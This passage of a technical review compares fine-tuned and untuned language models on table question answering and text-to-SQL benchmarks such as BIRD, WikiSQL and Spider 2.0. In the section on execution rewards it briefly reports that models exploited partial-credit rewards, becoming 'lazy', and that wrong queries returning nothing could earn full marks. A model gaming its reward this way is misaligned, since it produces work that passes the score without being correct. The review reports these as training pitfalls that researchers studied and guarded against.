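|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 59.6 | 69.2 | 64.3 | 59.4 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 66.2 | 80.1 | 61.7 | 58.7 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 49.3 | 67.4 | 53.4 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 63.8 | 79.9 | 60.1 | 53.3 | 49.2 |
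| GLM-4 9B, untuned | 53.6 | 66.2 | 51.1 | 55.1 | 22.4 |
| GLM-4 9B, tuned | 57.6 | 76.3 | 48.6 | 45.3 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, untuned | 68.5 | 82.6 | 76.2 | 73.1 | 34.6 |

The overall score also includes data analysis and multi-turn conversation. Zhu and colleagues conclude that small tuned models can match GPT-4o-mini, and the tuned Qwen model's average is within 2.3 points of it. But much of Qwen's gain comes from the table structure task, in which models report how many rows and columns a table has and which of its cells are merged. Without that task, tuning raises the Qwen model's average only from 66.3 to 68.4, against 75.3 for GPT-4o-mini, and the GLM model doesn't improve. Tuning made the models better at looking up facts and describing a table's layout, but it made two of the three slightly worse at arithmetic.

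Changing the table format can produce some of the gain in structure scores without training. The main tests used Markdown, a plain text format with no standard way to mark merged cells. When Zhu and colleagues used HTML, the format of web pages, the untuned Llama model's structure score rose from 15.8 to 31.3, almost half of the improvement from tuning. GPT-4o's score rose from 50.8 to 73.0, well above that of any tuned model.

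The training data also favoured the tuned models. Zhu and colleagues drew the training questions from the same generated pool as the test questions, and the two sets may cover the same tables. They had larger models, including GPT-4o, write the training answers, and checked whether those models agreed but didn't have people review the answers. The small models were therefore partly learning to imitate larger ones.

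Tuning had a larger effect on the industrial tables of *ReasonTabQA* (2026), but the tuned model remained far behind larger untuned ones. *ReasonTabQA* started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and tuned it further with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning.

| Model | All tables | Simple | Medium | Complex |
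|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, untuned | 11.9 | 17.7 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, tuned | 34.5 | 37.4 | 32.0 | 29.3 |
| 14 billion parameters, untuned | 39.9 | 43.4 | 37.1 | 33.4 |
| 32 billion parameters, untuned | 53.6 | 58.6 | 48.4 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, untuned | 55.8 | 58.5 | 52.6 | 52.9 |

Tuning raised accuracy on complex tables from 3.5% to 29.3%, but the untuned 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher. The pattern is the same on TableEval, where the untuned Qwen2.5-14B scored 70.0 and the tuned 7B version scored 66.2.

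Reinforcement learning did somewhat better in *Table-R1: Region-based Reinforcement Learning for Table Understanding* (2025), which trains models to identify the relevant region of a table before answering. Its tests cover TableBench, WikiTableQuestions and WikiSQL. Overall, a tuned model with 3 billion parameters beat the untuned 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, and a tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o by 6.2 points. Taken together, these experiments suggest that tuning a small model for tables helps very roughly as much as doubling its size. This makes tuning more useful to someone who must run a model on modest hardware than to someone who can use a large one.

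### Nested headers

HiTab tests models on tables with nested headers, where a figure's meaning depends on several labels. For example, a "foreign-born" column might be under "Ontario", and a model that reads only "foreign-born" may use the wrong number.

*Table-R1: Inference-Time Scaling for Table Reasoning* (2025) describes a different model with the same name, trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions on HiTab and other table benchmarks. The paper compares the model's responses to the same questions at different stages of training. As training went on, the model began to split complex questions into steps, name the columns it was using, and handle arithmetic and dates better. Nested headers make it hard to pick the right column, so this training plausibly helps on HiTab. However, the compared responses were selected examples, which are better evidence of how the model's behaviour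 changed than of how much its accuracy improved.

Large untuned models do fairly well on HiTab once a program simplifies the headers. ProgramTab joins the levels of each header into one name, separated by colons, and scored 83.6% with GPT-4o-mini. TabGR does much the same, but also repeats merged row labels on every row they cover, and scored 74.3% with Qwen2-72B. Guo and colleagues list an untuned GPT-4 system called E5 at 85.1%. These systems use different models and prompts, so it is hard to say which way of simplifying works best.

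More realistic tables remain difficult. Wang, Gan and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on RealHiTBench, a benchmark of complex hierarchical tables, and it scored 48.2% on 2,384 questions with objective answers. A prompting method that goes through the table row by row scored 49.2% with the table in Markdown and 53.1% after another program had recovered the header levels. TabGR, with the same recovered levels, scored 54.1%. These methods may help a little, but the model still gets almost half of the questions wrong.

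### WikiSQL after cleaning

StructGPT trailed the fine-tuned TAPEX by 35.1 points on WikiSQL, although the questions are simple, probably in large part because ChatGPT didn't know the benchmark's conventions. Pihulski, Charchut and colleagues (2025), in *LLMSQL*, examined the data and found that many gold queries didn't work as written. They corrected the following problems:

- 140 tables had a column without a name.
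- Some numbers were stored as text, with commas or plus signs.
- Some tables and questions appeared more than once. Removing the duplicates left 80,330 of the 80,654 questions.
- 49% of the gold queries returned nothing, mostly because of capital letters. One question asks about "butler CC (ks)", while its query looks for "Butler CC (KS)".

Pihulski and colleagues fixed the capitalization by changing the questions as well as the queries, so names in most questions now match the table cells exactly. This makes the cleaned benchmark easier than real use, where people don't type names exactly as a database stores them.

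About 10% of WikiSQL's gold queries still match no rows, so a wrong query that also finds nothing can score a point. Some gold queries use the wrong function. For "How many people attended when the opponent was twins?", the gold query counts the matching games instead of adding up the attendance. A model that correctly adds up the attendance is marked wrong, whereas a model trained on WikiSQL could learn to reproduce such mistakes.

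Pihulski and colleagues then had models write SQL for the cleaned questions:

| Model | Parameters | Zero-shot | Five examples | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2 billion | 5.7 | 22.4 | over 90 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 53.4 | over 90 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 3.8 billion | 24.7 | 62.1 | over 90 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.3 billion | 60.9 | 64.3 | over 90 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21.5 billion | 47.3 | 71.8 | about 78 |
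| DeepSeek-V3 | 685 billion | 77.3 | 83.5 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 685 billion | 88.4 | 86.6 | |
| o4-mini | undisclosed | 85.5 | 86.5 | |

The zero-shot scores come from 1,000 random questions, and the five-example scores come from the whole dataset. The tuned scores come from the test set alone, with five examples in the prompt. Differences of two or three points between columns therefore mean little.

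Of all the experiments on tables, this one shows the largest benefit from tuning small models. Tuning raised Llama 3.2 from 5.7% to over 90%, about as high as DeepSeek-R1, a model more than 500 times its size. Much of the improvement probably came from learning the expected form of the answer. The untuned models often wrote needlessly complicated queries or used functions that the database program didn't support. A single example raised Qwen 2.5 from 20.6% to 53.7%, which suggests that the model could already write some SQL.

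The strongest untuned models have almost caught up with tuned ones. On LLMSQL, DeepSeek-R1 came within a few points of the tuned small models without any examples, whereas StructGPT trailed tuned models by 35.1 points in 2023. The two results are only loosely comparable, because StructGPT had ChatGPT answer from the cells and LLMSQL requires SQL. Pihulski and colleagues also marked generously, accepting a response if any of its first ten queries gave the right result.

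The training may explain the odd gpt-oss-20b result. Pihulski and colleagues tuned this model with LoRA, which saves computation by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged, and they applied it to only a few parts of the network. They also capped every response at 256 tokens, which may have cut the model off, since it reasons at length before it answers. They suggest that larger models need longer or more specialised training. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion also stayed below 90%.

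WikiSQL covers only a small part of what people ask of real databases. Its queries contain no joins, but Pihulski and colleagues cite an analysis of 8.1 million queries at Uber in which 62% contained one.

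## Turning questions into database queries

A WikiSQL question needs one table, but questions about a working database often need several. BIRD has been the main benchmark for such questions since 2023. Its maintainers keep the 1,789 test questions secret and run submitted systems on them, so developers can't train on them or adjust prompts to them. With that many questions, a score near 75% has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

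BIRD also has a public development set of 1,534 questions, which most papers use because anyone can run it. Scores on the development set and the hidden test are not directly comparable. GPT-4 scored 46.35% on the development set and 54.89% on the hidden test, and most later systems have also done somewhat better on the hidden test.

### The lead on BIRD from 2023 to 2026

The table gives hidden-test scores for systems that led or came close. Scores up to July 2024 come from the BIRD leaderboard.

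| Date | System | Tuned on the task? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | T5-3B | Yes | 24.05 |
| July 2023 | GPT-4 | No | 54.89 |
| October 2023 | CodeS-15B | Yes | 60.37 |
| January 2024 | MCS-SQL, a pipeline around GPT-4 | No | 65.45 |
| July 2024 | Distillery, a pipeline around GPT-4o | Not stated | 71.83 |
| May 2025 | Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, 32 billion parameters | Yes | 71.83 |
| September 2025 | Databricks model, 32 billion parameters, with voting | Yes | 75.68 |
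| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tuned by Google, with voting | Yes | 76.13 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No | about 70.9 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | No | about 72.8 |
| Mid-2026 | Gemini-SQL2 | Probably | 80.04 |
| | Data engineers and database students | | 92.96 |

Tuned models trailed plain GPT-4 for only three months. In October 2023 CodeS-15B, an open model from Renmin University of China, beat it by 5.5 points after tuning, and even the 7-billion-parameter version scored 59.25%. Pipelines that researchers built around GPT-4 improved from 55.90% in August 2023 to 65.45% in January 2024, which put untuned models back in front. The January pipeline raised GPT-4's score by about 10 points, about twice CodeS-15B's lead over plain GPT-4.

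Snowflake's Arctic, a single 32-billion-parameter model, scored 71.83% with one attempt per question, matching the score Distillery had reached ten months earlier with a pipeline. Snowflake's *Smaller Models, Smarter SQL* calls this the highest score of any open or proprietary model, but that was true only of single models.

The 2026 figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, which gives them as approximate, probably because someone read them off Google's chart. Two of the strongest general models of early 2026 scored slightly below tuned 32-billion-parameter models from 2025. GPT-5.5 was about 3 points behind the Databricks model with voting and less than 1 point behind the same model with a single attempt (73.56%).

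Google has not revealed whether it tuned Gemini-SQL2, which is built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company had published no paper, API or model card when it announced the score. The evidence points towards tuning. *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*, a DeepLearning.AI news digest, places the score on BIRD's single-model track, and Google's previous record on that track came from a tuned model. *A new top score* (Pourreza and Kubik, 2025) describes how Google built that model. The team ran every gold query in BIRD's training set and dropped those that failed or returned nothing. Several language models then checked whether the remaining queries answered their questions. Google tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro on what was left, together with related tasks such as planning and self-correction. At test time the model wrote up to seven queries per question, and the final answer was chosen by vote.

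Gemini-SQL2's place on the track does not prove that Google tuned it, because Google's chart also includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Even if Google did, plain Gemini 3.1 Pro has no hidden-test score for comparison, so Gemini-SQL2's lead of about 7 points over GPT-5.5 could come from the training, a better starting model, or voting.

Newer entries have raised the record slightly. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* lists Agentar-Scale-SQL at 81.67%, and Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* puts the top of the leaderboard at 82% in August 2026, which is probably the same entry. Agentar-Scale-SQL is a pipeline that is hard to classify. *LIMIT* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) files it under prompting with closed models, but also puts CHASE-SQL there, which Pourreza and Kubik describe as having a trained agent that selects among the candidate queries. Many of the best pipelines are partly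 tuned, so the top scores on the full leaderboard are weak evidence of how well zero-shot models perform.

Thinking Machines also reports scores of around 85% for two leading general models of 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. These scores appear to come from a corrected version of 500 public BIRD questions. On that version, a tuned model called ReViSQL reached 93.0% by voting among 16 candidates, according to *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026). Correcting the answer key changes every model's score, so neither number belongs in the table above, where 85% would put untuned models ahead again.

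### Training on whether the query works

Developers trained the fine-tuned models of 2023 to reproduce the exact text of the gold query for each question. For SQL, this penalizes correct queries that are written differently, such as those that put their joins in another order. The leading models of 2025 added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores each query by running it.

The reward in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* has three levels:

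$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the query returns the same result as the gold query}\\ 0.1 & \text{if it runs but returns a different result}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Snowflake's researchers had the model write 16 queries for each question and compared them using GRPO, the method Chen and colleagues used for KnowCoder-A1. For example, if four queries get rewards of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, their training signals are +1.72, −0.49, −0.49 and −0.74. The correct query becomes more likely, and the one that doesn't run gets the largest penalty.

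The 0.1 reward for SQL that runs matters most when every query in the group is wrong. If three of the four queries run and one doesn't, each of the three gets a signal of +0.58 and the other gets −1.73. This teaches the model to write SQL that runs, which is useful early in training. But GRPO scales each signal by the spread of rewards in the group, so a reward of 0.1 here has about as much effect as a reward of 1 in other groups, and training also makes the three wrong queries more likely.

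Two further terms keep the model from changing too fast. The full objective is

$$\mathcal J=\mathbb E\left[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\left(r_i\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\right)\right]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\hat A_i$ is the signal for query $i$ and $r_i$ is the probability that the updated model writes that query, divided by the probability before the update. Snowflake set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. Once a good query has become 1.2 times as likely as before, making it likelier still no longer raises the objective, and the model needs fresh attempts to go further. The last term penalises distance from the model that Snowflake started with.

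*A State-of-the-Art SQL Reasoning Model using RLVR* (Ali, Baheti and colleagues, 2025), from Databricks, describes a simpler method. The reward is 1 for a matching result, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for invalid SQL. In the offline stage of training, the model wrote several queries for each question, a program scored them, and the model trained on this stored collection. In the online stage that followed, it wrote new queries as it improved, and each update used the latest ones.

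Both teams found that details outside the reward mattered a good deal:

- Many gold queries in the training sets return nothing. Under an execution reward, any wrong query that also returns nothing would earn full marks, so Snowflake dropped these questions and those that ran for more than five seconds, about 1,400 from BIRD and 1,700 from Spider.
- Adding raw synthetic questions lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score on BIRD's development set from 64.9% to 64.6%. Snowflake then kept only those questions that an earlier trained model had answered correctly at least once in ten tries, and the score rose to 66.5%.
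- A better prompt raised the 32-billion-parameter model from 67.9% to 70.5% with the training otherwise unchanged.
- More finely graded rewards made the model "lazy", in the researchers' word: it settled for partial credit.

Better prompts help untuned models too. The same kind of prompt raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 57.4% to 65.1%, a larger improvement than reinforcement learning gave the biggest Arctic model.

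Execution rewards give little guidance when every attempt at a question fails, a problem Chen and colleagues had with KnowCoder-A1. In *COAL-SQL*, Cai, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that every attempt failed on 15.1% of their training questions before training began. Most of these questions needed nested queries, joins over many tables or combined calculations. Cai and colleagues had a stronger model write a worked solution for each failed question, with the gold query as a reference. They kept the solution only if its SQL returned the right result, and trained the weaker model to imitate it. Imitation and rewards serve different purposes, and the most accurate systems use both.

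### The same model before and after tuning

Comparing Arctic with its two earlier stages separates these jobs. Arctic started from OmniSQL, a Qwen2.5-Coder model given supervised training on 2.5 million synthetic examples. The scores are for BIRD's development set, with one attempt per question.

| Parameters | Qwen2.5-Coder, untuned | OmniSQL, after supervised training | Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, after reinforcement learning |
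|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 50.9 | 63.9 | 68.9 |
| 14 billion | 61.5 | 64.2 | 70.1 |
| 32 billion | 64.5 | 64.5 | 70.5 |

Supervised training raised the smallest model's score by 13 points and the middle one's by 2.7, but left the largest one's unchanged. Reinforcement learning then added 5 to 6 points at every size. The effects of the two steps can't be fully separated, because Snowflake also changed the prompt and added data in the last one. But Ali and colleagues got nearly the same result for the large model with their own method. The untuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder scored 64.8%, rising to 67.4% after their offline stage and 70.8% after the online one. Both teams gained 6.0 points in total, which is the best available estimate of the gap between untuned and fine-tuned versions of a strong model of that generation on BIRD. The gap between Arctic and Beskorovainyi's sparsely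 prompted Qwen2.5-Coder is much larger, at 15.6 points.

*Optimizing Small Language Models for NL2SQL via Chain-of-Thought Fine-Tuning*, by Solanki, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) at Google, reports the same pattern on Spider. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and two versions of Gemini 2.5, and tested them on 600 questions chosen to be harder than Spider's usual mix.

| Model | Untuned | Tuned on questions and queries | Tuned on reasoning and queries |
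|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 36.17 | 45.33 | 54.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.17 | 72.50 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 73.00 | 73.83 | |

For the last column, each training example also included worked reasoning before the final query: analysing the question, choosing the tables and columns, planning the joins, and checking the query. This doubled the small model's gain, from 9 points to 18.

Most of that gain came from a drop in queries that failed to execute. The untuned Qwen model wrote 223 of them, and the version trained on reasoning wrote 106. Correct answers rose by 110, while the number of queries that ran but returned the wrong result hardly changed, from 160 to 167. Tuning seems to have taught the model to write valid SQL for the given schema, which the larger models could already do.

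Solanki and colleagues go further and argue that tuning harms large models by making them match memorised patterns instead of reasoning. The evidence for this is thin. On the full 600 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered four fewer correctly after tuning and Flash-Lite answered five more, differences that could easily be due to chance. On the 40 hardest questions, Flash fell from 62.5% to 57.5%, a difference of two questions. They also never tuned a Gemini model on worked reasoning, the method that helped Qwen most. Together with the OmniSQL row for 32 billion parameters, their results support a narrower claim, that training a strong model to copy gold queries barely improves it. Reinforcement learning added 6 points to a model that imitation had not improved.

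### SQLoom and its untuned rivals

Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *SQLoom*. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough to train on one consumer graphics card, from 62.9% to 88.7% on Spider's development set.

Their method trains the model on near misses. Take a question about students who took "at least two" "different courses". The right query contains `COUNT(DISTINCT course_id) >= 2`, and a common wrong one contains `COUNT(*) > 2`. Only a few words differ, so ordinary supervised training, which spreads its attention over the whole query, hardly penalises the error. An execution reward may miss it too if nobody in the database took the same course twice. Fu and colleagues therefore collect, for each such decision, a set $\mathcal P$ of correct outputs and a set $\mathcal N$ of wrong ones, and add this loss:

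$$\ell=-\log\frac{\sum_{y\in\mathcal P}e^{\beta s(y)}}{\sum_{y\in\mathcal P\cup\mathcal N}e^{\beta s(y)}}.$$

Here $s(y)$ measures how much more likely the model is to write $y$ than it was after a short warm-up. The loss is 0.69 when one correct and one incorrect version are equally favoured, and it approaches zero as the correct one becomes more favoured. Other correct ways of writing the query are also in $\mathcal P$, so they are not penalised.

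The near misses in the sets cover three kinds of error: words that the grammar or schema forbids, fragments that don't match the question, and clauses that no longer fit together after another clause changes. GPT-4 generates most of them. A program then checks each one by running it on the original database and on small altered copies that contain repeated rows and borderline values. Zhong, Yu and Klein's test suites use the same idea for scoring rather than training. With ordinary supervised training on the same data, the model scored 8.8 points lower on Spider's test set and 10.3 points lower on BIRD's development set, so the near misses account for a large part of the gain.

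Fu and colleagues also compare the tuned model with general-purpose models prompted without examples. The best of these, Qwen3-235B, is 138 times larger than the tuned model and scored 13.4 points lower, at 75.3%. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the before-and-after one. The reasoning and code models scored lowest, and most of their failures contained no final SQL because the model reached its output limit while still reasoning. For this reason, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters scored below its own 8-billion-parameter version. A longer limit would have cost more money, but the reasoning and code models' scores don't measure how well they write SQL.

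The other untuned scores also look too low. Plain ChatGPT scored 75.2% on the same questions in StructGPT's tests of August 2023, matching the best untuned model here. DeepSeek-V3 scored about 61%, below the untuned Qwen3-1.7B, but Snowflake's researchers measured it at 85.5% on Spider's test set. They also got 87.5% there from an untuned Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, against 89.2% for SQLoom. When the untuned model is well prompted, the gap on Spider is closer to 2 points than to 13.

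The training still achieved a lot for such a small model. SQLoom writes a query in 0.42 seconds on ordinary hardware, and its accuracy drops by at most 0.6 points on versions of Spider with reworded questions. On BIRD's development set, Fu and colleagues report 73.4% without the hints and 76.8% with them, which would put a model of 1.7 billion parameters ahead of every tuned 32-billion-parameter model above. This result is surprising enough that it needs to be confirmed on the hidden test set. The comparison also may not be quite equal, because SQLoom's final stage adds three similar solved questions about the same database to the prompt, although this accounts for only 0.7 to 2.1 points on Spider.

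Practice on the right database may also partly explain a result from Ma and colleagues. They tuned Qwen3-8B on only 796 examples and got 66.9% on BIRD's development set, or 69.1% with voting, about the level of the 7-billion-parameter Arctic model. They chose the examples from 24,457 synthetic questions, using a method that favours sets covering every table in the target databases. The model therefore seems to have practised on the databases in the test, though not on the test questions. The result is still useful, because a company could do the same with its own database. But the small number of examples is less remarkable than it first seems, because Arctic had to handle databases it had never seen.

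### Spider 2.0 and unfamiliar databases

The databases in Spider 2.0 are far larger than BIRD's. Companies run such databases on Google's BigQuery or Snowflake, each with its own dialect of SQL. Many tasks require several steps, such as reading documentation, running trial queries and repairing errors. In the original study, an untuned agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 17.0% of the tasks, according to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, compared with 73.0% on BIRD.

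Snowflake's test on the part of Spider 2.0 that uses SQLite, a small database program, comes closest to comparing tuned and untuned models. That part has only 135 questions, and each model got one attempt without trial queries. The table also lists other benchmarks, including EHRSQL, which covers hospital records, and ScienceBenchmark, which covers scientific databases.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, untuned | Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 14B, tuned | GPT-4o, untuned |
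|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, development set | 61.5 | 70.1 | 61.9 |
| Spider, test set | 86.6 | 89.4 | 83.2 |
| Spider-DK (questions that need outside knowledge) | 73.6 | 79.4 | 72.9 |
| ScienceBenchmark | 52.2 | 58.2 | 55.5 |
| EHRSQL | 31.6 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Spider 2.0, SQLite part | 11.1 | 16.3 | 17.0 |

Tuning raised the model's score on all six benchmarks, so it learned something more general than patterns specific to BIRD and Spider. It beat GPT-4o by 6 to 8 points on the three benchmarks closest to its training data, but by under 3 on the scientific databases, and it trailed by 4 points on hospital records. On Spider 2.0 the two were effectively tied, with GPT-4o solving 23 questions and the tuned model 22.

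Narrow training may even lower scores on databases like these. OmniSQL with 7 billion parameters scored 13.3% on the SQLite questions. After reinforcement learning on BIRD alone, it scored 8.9%, while its BIRD score rose by 3.7 points. With Spider and synthetic questions added to the training data, it scored 11.9%. These differences amount to two to six questions, so they are only a hint, but they are consistent with the table.

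All these Spider 2.0 scores date from 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved so much since then that current agents probably score far higher. Tuning can still help on such databases if the training data is good. Thinking Machines tuned Qwen3-235B on BIRD's original training set and, separately, on an expert-corrected version. They report that the corrected version improved accuracy by 12% on the SQLite part of Spider 2.0 and by 14% on the Snowflake part. They compared only the two tuned models, so the result doesn't show how much better either was than an untuned one.

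## Finding, reading and combining the relevant data

To answer a question, a model has to read the data as text, find the relevant part, and combine facts from several rows, tables or triples. A fine-tuned model has practised these steps on thousands of similar questions. If untuned models fall behind mainly at these steps, a better table format, better search or a chance to fix mistakes should close much of the gap without training. Such aids recover some accuracy, but several widely used ones recover little.

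### From a table to a string

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so linearisation has to flatten the table. Here are two rows of the Olympics table in Markdown and in HTML:

```
| Year | Nations | City | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 201 | Athens | Greece |
| 2008 | 204 | Beijing | China |
```

```html
<table>
<tr><th>Year</th><th>Nations</th><th>City</th><th>Country</th></tr>
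<tr><td>2004</td><td>201</td><td>Athens</td><td>Greece</td></tr>
<tr><td>2008</td><td>204</td><td>Beijing</td><td>China</td></tr>
</table>
```

Writing the table as text keeps cells in the same row together but separates cells in the same column. In the table, 204 is directly below 201, but in the text three other cells come between them, and in a table with 30 columns there would be 29. Nothing beside 204 marks it as a number of nations, so the model has to infer this from the cell's position in its row.

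JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, makes the prompt longer because it repeats the column name next to every value (`"nations": 204`). *TABQAWORLD* (2026) reports that JSON helped models look up cells but hurt them on questions that require computing over several rows in order.

Merged cells cause another problem. HTML can mark them, but CSV (plain values with commas between them), like Markdown, can't. To see how much this matters, Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, built 1,089 synthetic tables and gave them to five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in six formats. One format was their own extension of Markdown, which adds marks for merged cells. The table shows average scores for five of the formats:

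| Format | Accuracy | Tokens per table |
|---|---|---|
| CSV | 80.8 | 149 |
| Markdown | 81.0 | 217 |
| Extended Markdown | 81.3 | 228 |
| HTML | 81.2 | 392 |
| LaTeX | 77.7 | 227 |

CSV did about as well as HTML with less than half the tokens. LaTeX did worse, largely because the scoring program could not read some of the responses.

The test probably understates the value of marking merged cells. GPT-5-mini wrote the questions, and Kim and colleagues kept only those on which two small models agreed with its answer. This filter would remove many questions that depend on a confusing header. Accuracy was lower on tables with merged cells, and lower still on tables with nested headers, but those tables were also larger.

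On real documents, the best format depends on the model. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) tested 11 agents on the same documents in HTML and in a form of Markdown that keeps header levels. Seven did better with HTML, and most differences were modest. The GPT models did at least as well with HTML, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did clearly better with Markdown. In *TeleTables* (2026), a benchmark of tables from telecom documents, HTML was best for most models, but Markdown was competitive and used 42% fewer tokens. Images of the tables gave worse results than either format. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 77.2% with images and 85.6% with HTML.

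Older models were more sensitive to how the input was formatted. *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites a 2024 study in which reordering the input or omitting the marks that separate its parts lowered performance by up to 20%. For strong models in 2026, the choice between sensible formats explains at most a few points of the gap between zero-shot and fine-tuned models.

Training can make a model more dependent on one format. *Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering* (2026) describes a system trained on top of Qwen3-4B that lost accuracy when given tables in a format it had not been trained on. Training on that format restored most of the lost accuracy.

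The order of rows and columns also affects accuracy. Wang, Gan and colleagues shuffled the tables of WikiTableQuestions three times, and the scores of a few-shot prompt and two pipelines changed with each shuffle. They attribute this to language models' tendency to miss information in the middle of a long input. Part of the change may instead arise because shuffling the rows changes the correct answer to questions such as "who is the first listed player".

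### Triples or prose

A knowledge graph loses less than a table when a program writes it out, because every triple contains the name of its relation. Some researchers nevertheless turn triples into ordinary sentences first, on the theory that language models read prose better. Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, tested this with 800 Wikipedia passages whose facts human annotators had already listed as triples. Each model answered questions from the passage or from the triples in random order. GPT-4's scores were:

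| Questions | From the passage | From shuffled triples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hop | 59.2 | 75.5 |
| 2 hops | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| 3 hops | 17.7 | 25.3 |

Four other models also did better with triples than with passages at every number of hops. The comparison somewhat favours triples, because Dai and colleagues generated the questions from them and the passages contain much other information. Still, an untuned model apparently doesn't need a program to rewrite or sort the triples first.

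### How models read a table internally

Wang, Qin and colleagues studied what happens inside 16 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using 500 questions from each of WikiTableQuestions, TabFact, HiTab and AIT-QA, a benchmark of airline tables.

A language model processes its input in a series of layers, of which Llama 3.1 8B has 32. In each layer, attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the token that the model is writing. If $p_j$ is the share of the table's attention that falls on token $j$, the entropy

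$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

measures how widely the attention is spread. It is 4.6 when 100 tokens get equal shares, 0.69 when two do, and 0 when one token gets everything.

Wang, Qin and colleagues describe three phases in which a model scans a table, locates the relevant cells and amplifies their effect on the answer. They found that the entropy of the model's attention over the table started high, fell to its lowest point in the middle layers, and rose again. For the question "which nation won the most gold medals?", the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B spread its attention over the whole medal table, and a middle layer concentrated on the cell "China" and the header "Gold". The table's contribution to the output grew in the late layers.

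To test whether the models depend on this pattern, they hid the table from one quarter of the layers at a time in five models. Hiding it from either of the first two quarters lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points. TAMA, a version of Llama tuned on tables, lost 58.8 and 56.3 points for the first two quarters but only 6.5 for the last. The Qwen models lost a lot of accuracy whichever quarter was blocked, so the idea that late layers only amplify fits Llama better. The experiment shows that early layers need access to the table. It is weaker evidence that scanning and locating are separate steps, because blocking either one lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

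In a second test, Wang, Qin and colleagues used 200 lookup questions to check whether the correct cell was among the 20 that got the most attention in layers 10 to 15. It was not among them for 52.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers and 74.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's. This suggests that failing to locate the cell causes many wrong lookups, though misplaced attention could also result from misreading the question. The test is lenient too, because 20 cells are almost half of the 42 in the medal table. Even when the 20 cells included the correct one, Llama answered wrongly 34.4% of the time and Qwen 28.8%, so locating the cell was not enough.

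Tuned models showed the same three phases, with somewhat more attention on the table. The attention heads (the parts of each layer that compute the weights) that mattered most for tables were largely ones that earlier work had linked to copying information from any text, in tuned and untuned models alike. Tuning therefore seems to strengthen an existing ability to read tables. The scores of two model families, with tables in Markdown, suggest that much of the benefit comes after the reading:

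| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 62.2 | 67.2 |
| Table-R1-7B, tuned on tables | 69.8 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 57.0 | 62.4 |
| Table-R1-8B, tuned on tables | 70.9 | 82.3 |

The gap between the tuned and untuned models was 7.6 points for the Qwen pair and 13.9 for the Llama pair when they answered directly, and 15.1 and 19.9 when they wrote out their reasoning. Tuning had taught the models to make better use of written reasoning about tables, at least on benchmarks like these. HiTab was also part of Table-R1's training.

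### Finding the right tables and columns

Table and column names can make the relevant data in a database hard to find. StructGPT scored 12.8 points lower when Spider's questions used synonyms for the words in the schema. Abbreviations are even harder. If the Olympics database called its `nations` column `noc_ct`, short for "National Olympic Committee count", a model given only the schema might not connect it with a question about countries.

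In *ZAS-SQL*, Zheng, Gou and Zhang (2026) measured how common such problems are. They ran DeepSeek-V3 zero-shot on Spider's training questions, where it scored 80.1%, and had a language model sort the 1,725 failures. Most involved needlessly complicated queries, missing information about what columns mean, or complex questions that the model got wrong in a single pass. To supply the missing information, they added ten sample values per column and had a language model describe each table and column. With these additions, eight rules and a vote among repeated attempts, accuracy was 87.2% on the development set. They call the method zero-shot, but two experts wrote the rules from failures on Spider's training set, so the label is generous, as it was for C3.

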